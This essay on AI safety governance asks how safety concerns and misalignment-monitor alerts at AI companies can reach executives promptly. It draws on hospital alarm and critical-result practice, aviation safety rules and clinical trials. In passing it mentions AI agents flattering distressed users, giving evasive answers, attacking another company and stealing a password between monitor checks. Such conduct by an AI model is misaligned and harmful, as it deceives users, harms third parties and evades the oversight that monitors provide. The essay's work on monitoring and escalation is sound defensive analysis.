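The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), the current rules for the American hospitals it accredits, require each hospital to define which test results are critical, write down who reports them to whom and how much time may pass, and check how promptly staff do it. Each hospital sets its own time limit. In Croatia, the *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, guidance for medical laboratories, suggest a limit of 30 minutes.

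A deadline needs a fallback for when nobody answers. Valley Medical Center's *Changes to Critical Lab Results Process in Latest Epic Upgrade* (2026) describes how the hospital's computer system notifies the doctor or other provider directly of critical lab results. If that person doesn't acknowledge the result within ten minutes, laboratory staff phone the ward.

Acknowledgements can be very fast. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports*, analysed 53,639 critical results from a large Chinese hospital. The median time to acknowledgement was 35 seconds, and staff acknowledged about 95% of results within 15 minutes. The emergency department had the highest share of results that took longer than 15 minutes, at 9.5%. The study left out records with missing times, so it wouldn't include results that nobody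 acknowledged.

He and colleagues also couldn't see when anyone treated the patients. At an American veterans' hospital in 2007 and 2008, clinicians failed to follow up within four weeks on 7.3% of the urgent imaging alerts they had opened and 9.7% of those they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high when the alert went to two people, perhaps because each expected the other to deal with it. The odds were much lower when the radiologist also spoke to someone.

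When anyone at an AI company first writes down a safety concern, the company could send it to one named person, who would have a working day from then to reply with the next step and a date for it. Without a reply, the concern would go to that person's manager, and a day later to an executive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers only alerts from monitors. If this two-day rule had applied to employees' concerns, the observation of late May 2026 should have reached an executive that same week, unless someone had acknowledged it and decided it was unimportant.

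The rule's main drawback is the staff time it takes, but it could also backfire. A tester has to decide whether a doubt is worth starting a clock, and may put off writing it down, whereas a laboratory can define a dangerous potassium level in advance. Better software won't necessarily speed up reporting. *How do we utilize information technology* (2025) reports that new tools in one group of clinical laboratories reduced phone calls and complaints but did not change how long critical results took to report.

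### A tester's doubt in the launch document

A company could record a tester's safety concern in the same document as the A/B test result, along with the concern's severity, the tester's confidence in it and some evidence. The entries below are invented.

| Finding | Size | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users prefer the new version | 52% to 48% | High | 10,000 users |
| The model flatters people who are upset | Severity 3 of 4: could make a personal crisis worse | 25%, from two testers | 12 saved conversations |

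Even a rough number should make executives more likely to weigh the doubt against the A/B result. They can also read a few of the saved conversations in ten minutes, whereas the Argentine bank's distant approvers had no similar way to check a loan officer's score.

A record of past doubts and how they turned out would also help. Suppose testers gave each of 40 doubts a 25% chance of being a real fault, and 10 were. An executive who has never met the testers then has some reason to trust their next 25% estimate. With only 40 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, and a small team might need years to collect that many, so it would make sense to pool all the testers' records at first.

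Testers may exaggerate severity. If a rating of 4 automatically delays a launch, a tester who badly wants a delay has a reason to choose it, though the same records would eventually show who does this. Executives might also start watching the average score and miss a hazard it doesn't cover, as happened at Texas City.

Similarly, the Joint Commission requires hospitals to have written criteria for early signs that a patient is getting worse and to specify how staff should respond. These criteria work best for problems doctors have seen many times, so an AI company would still need an "other" category with space for testers to explain the problem.

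### Reaching someone who can act

*Safety Management Systems*, a US federal aviation regulation in the eCFR, requires airlines and many aircraft manufacturers to name an accountable executive with final authority over the company's operations and control of the money and staff those operations need. Managers report regularly to this executive on how well the safety system is working, and the executive must act on poor safety performance.

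These conditions rule out the common arrangement where a head of safety receives all the safety information but has to ask someone else for a budget. They also prevent the top executive from delegating the responsibility. Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety teams in 2026, but under aviation's definition he would probably still be the accountable executive, because he controls the company's resources.

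The regulation also requires a confidential system for employees to report hazards and suggest improvements without fear of reprisal. Some manufacturers must send the regulator a summary of these reports every six months. A company that finds a hazard it can't fix alone must tell any business partner that could help.

The weakness of relying on an accountable executive is that this person usually wants the flight to leave or the product to launch. NASA's technical authority was meant to solve this by separating safety requirements from the schedule. An AI company could keep an accountable executive and also let staff raise safety concerns directly with the board, so that one person doesn't decide which concerns reach it.

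Directors can't read everything, so the company would need a rule for what reaches them. They could receive every severe concern that remains open after, say, two weeks, in the words of the person who raised it. They could also read a random sample of concerns that managers had closed. Suppose managers close 200 in a quarter, 20 of them wrongly. Directors who read 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one mistake. They might not recognise the mistake, which is a reason to have at least one director with technical experience or to pay for an independent adviser.

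Introducing a whole safety system takes time. When the American aviation regulator extended its safety-system requirements beyond the large airlines in 2024, it gave existing charter operators and manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. A reporting line to the board is a much smaller change, which a company could probably make within weeks.

### A signature to go ahead

When decision-makers have heard a warning but are inclined to continue anyway, a company can make a launch or test pause by default while a serious concern remains open, unless a named person signs a written reason to proceed. The signed reason would show who made the decision and what they knew, though it wouldn't make the decision itself any better.

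Medicine has a lot of experience with warnings that people may override. When doctors prescribe drugs by computer, alerts warn them about dangerous combinations. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

Asking for a response may not be enough. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin alongside certain painkillers. Doctors had to respond to the alert before continuing, but it worked no better than an ordinary alert they could ignore.

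A related trial at Penn Medicine used an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin with a particular antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

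Requiring a phone call seems to be a useful compromise. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital where doctors had to call the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. Most repeat tests were probably unnecessary, so the doctors may have agreed with the alerts.

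I expect signing a form would become routine at an AI company, as clicking through alerts does in a hospital. Explaining the reason to someone who could refuse, such as the director responsible for safety, would be harder to treat as a formality. The permission should also expire, so that approval to continue a test on Monday doesn't carry over to Friday, when staff know more.

AI companies do sometimes stop even when it slows them down. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, at a loss of some speed. This is evidence that the company is willing to stop after finding a problem, but it doesn't test a default rule, which matters most when nobody is sure whether there is a problem.

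### How many false pages would a strict rule cause?

The strictest version of the rule would pause a test and page someone after every alert. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 tests of its agents a week, and 10 involve real misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The rule would therefore pause about 109 tests a week, and about 100 of those would be harmless.

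If an alert system catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tests, a week with 10 real cases and 9,990 harmless tests produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Staff get about 14 false pages a day, and 92% of all their pages are false, because harmless tests are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the real cases.

Now suppose each alert goes through a second check before anyone gets a page. The check confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones.

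| Each week | Monitor only | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases that lead to a page | 9 | 8.1 |
| False pages | 100 | 5 |
| Share of pages that are real | 8% | 62% |
| Real cases missed | 1 | 1.9 |

The second check removes 95% of the false pages but misses almost one more real case a week, or about 47 a year. It also has to make different mistakes from the monitor. If both were AI models that flagged the same harmless behaviour, the second might confirm half of the false alerts and leave 50 false pages a week.

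The real numbers at an AI company could be much lower or higher. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that one OpenAI monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests of the system.

False alarms can also far outnumber real ones in hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false, slightly less than the 92% in the invented example.

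People get used to alarms like these. In 2010 a patient died in an American hospital after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it."

An alarm can also be correct without requiring anyone to do anything. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes research on about 5,000 alarms at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms were valid but only 13% called for action, and on the ordinary ward only 1% did. Nurses who had recently had more alarms that needed no action took longer to reach the bedside. Busier nurses may have been slower for other reasons, but the study itself, *Association between exposure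 to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, notes that people in psychology experiments also learn quickly to ignore alarms that are often false. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) later found a mean response time of over ten minutes in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 was valid in this sense, but staff decided that it didn't require action. People can learn not to act on a monitor's alerts, even accurate ones, if they usually find that no action is needed.

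The simplest way to cut false alarms is to sound an alarm only if its trigger persists. In a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a 30-second delay would have removed most of them. A delay makes sense when a sensor slips off a baby's foot, but it would be riskier for monitoring an AI agent, which could steal a password in five seconds and return to its task before the delay ended.

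A better solution for AI tests is to pause the test automatically after every alert, but page an engineer only if a second check finds reason to. The automatic pause is immediate and tires nobody, and the second check takes ten minutes. In the invented example, 109 pauses of ten minutes add up to about 18 hours of lost testing a week. If engineers then need an hour for each of the 13 remaining pages, the total is about 31 hours, compared with 109 hours if every alert paused a test for an hour. Not every test can restart cleanly after a pause, but the difference is large enough to make the software worth building. Staff should also look at a random sample of the alerts that the second check dismissed, or they'll never learn about the 47 real cases among them each year.

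### How a company could audit itself

Without waiting for an accident, a company could do the following once a year to find out whether safety signals reach its leaders more slowly than commercial ones.

1. Draw 30 commercial and 30 safety signals at random from the past year, with half of each group vague and half measured.
2. Take them from the places where signals start, such as testers' notes, monitor logs and customer complaints. A list of what executives received would leave out everything that never got to them.
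3. Find the dates on which someone recorded each signal and a decision-maker received it.
4. Treat a signal that never arrived as slower than all the others. The median still works as long as more than half arrived.
5. Compare the median latencies of vague safety signals with those of vague commercial ones, then do the same for the measured signals.

If each signal takes half a day to trace, the audit would take one person about six weeks. The results will be rough because each of the four groups has only 15 signals. If a group's signals are ordered from fastest to slowest, the true median time could plausibly lie anywhere between the times of the fourth and the twelfth. That is precise enough to distinguish a median of one day from a median of eight, but probably not two days from three.

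Automatic timestamps make reporting times much easier to track. *Critical Results Notification System in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) describes a radiology system that lets staff monitor reporting times continuously instead of reconstructing them later.

A company could measure how long testers hesitate before writing anything down by planting concerns and tracking them, much as many companies send their staff fake phishing e-mails. An auditor might give a tester an odd conversation, ask the tester to treat it like any other, and note the time. Another employee could get an equally vague complaint from an invented customer. Since the auditor knows exactly when each one started, the two delays are easy to compare.

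Planted concerns also add to the false alarms, so a few each quarter would be enough. Staff should know the exercise exists, and the auditor must be able to call it off before an executive delays a real launch. The auditor shouldn't report to anyone whose inbox is part of the test.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors what to consider when they judge a company's efforts to follow the law, including how it assesses the risks of new technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the guidance warns against an imbalance between the technology and resources a company puts into its business and those it gives to compliance. The guidance concerns criminal cases and doesn't require companies to measure how fast commercial and safety information reaches decision-makers, but a company that had measured this would have better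 evidence to offer than an organisation chart.

### Holding back the good news

A company could also make the two routes more equal by slowing the commercial one. Before a launch, testers would submit their judgement without seeing the A/B result, and the decision-maker would receive both on the same day. Otherwise, people could spend a week looking forward to a release because of good usage figures before they hear about the testers' doubts.

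Fixed reporting dates could also make the commercial figures more accurate. Doctors sometimes stop a clinical trial early because a new treatment seems to be working. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) sets out a plan to measure how far such trials exaggerate the benefit, since the doctors may have stopped when chance made the treatment look unusually good. A product team has the same problem if it checks an A/B test every day and ends it when the numbers look best, and it can avoid this by setting the end date in advance.

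Nobody should have to wait until a test ends to see evidence of harm. In many clinical trials, an independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running and can stop it if the treatment is hurting people. An AI company could let its safety staff check the data for signs of harm throughout an A/B test, while product managers wait for the final result.

The method has limits. A company can't delay news of a competitor's launch, and OpenAI's code red of December 2025 began with such news. Executives are also used to seeing live figures and may ask a friendly analyst for them. Delaying news of a fall in usage could hurt customers if the cause is a fault that engineers could fix. So it makes sense to delay only favourable test results for an unreleased model, since no customer needs the company to act on them quickly.

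### Is equal speed the right aim?

There is a good argument that safety signals shouldn't travel as fast as commercial ones. A 4% fall in usage among millions of people is almost certainly real, while a tester's first doubt usually turns out to be unfounded. If both reached the chief executive within an hour, the doubt would arrive before the checks that make it useful, and the chief executive would soon be dulled to alarms by too many false ones, as nurses in intensive care are. In the earlier example, the five days colleagues spent reproducing the evasive answers delayed the report but also confirmed it.

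The stakes also differ, which can be a reason for safety signals to travel faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fall in usage costs a company $200,000 for every day executives don't notice it. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a new model has a suspected fault, and that launching it with the fault would do $50 million of damage. The launch is ten days away, and a retest that would settle the matter takes three days.

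| Executives hear after | Cost of the delay in usage news | Expected cost of the delay in the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $200,000 | $0 |
| 7 days | $1.4 million | $0 |
| 8 days | $1.6 million | Up to $2.5 million |

The cost of delaying the usage news rises steadily. Delaying the safety doubt costs nothing for a week, then costs more than delaying the usage news, because there is no longer time for a retest before the launch. The last figure is a maximum because the company could still postpone the launch. On these numbers equal speed is the wrong aim, because the company can sensibly send the usage news first as long as the doubt arrives by day 7.

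This argument depends on knowing the deadline. That's fairly easy when there is a launch date, but nobody at OpenAI in May 2026 could have known that agents would attack another company in July. When the deadline is unknown and the possible harm is serious, it's safer to assume there is very little time.

The argument from reliability is also partly circular. Usage figures are reliable because companies have spent years and a great deal of money collecting them. If executives give safety signals a slower route because the signals are vague, companies have less reason to pay for better measurement, and the signals stay vague. Some will remain uncertain however much a company spends, because the harm is rare or nobody has seen it before.

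A reasonable compromise is to report a possible serious harm quickly but let the company's response depend on the evidence. The report should go to someone with authority to pause the work, not necessarily the chief executive, and should describe the harm and how uncertain it is in a sentence or two. This would still produce some false alarms, and the company would have to count them to find out whether recipients were still reading the reports.
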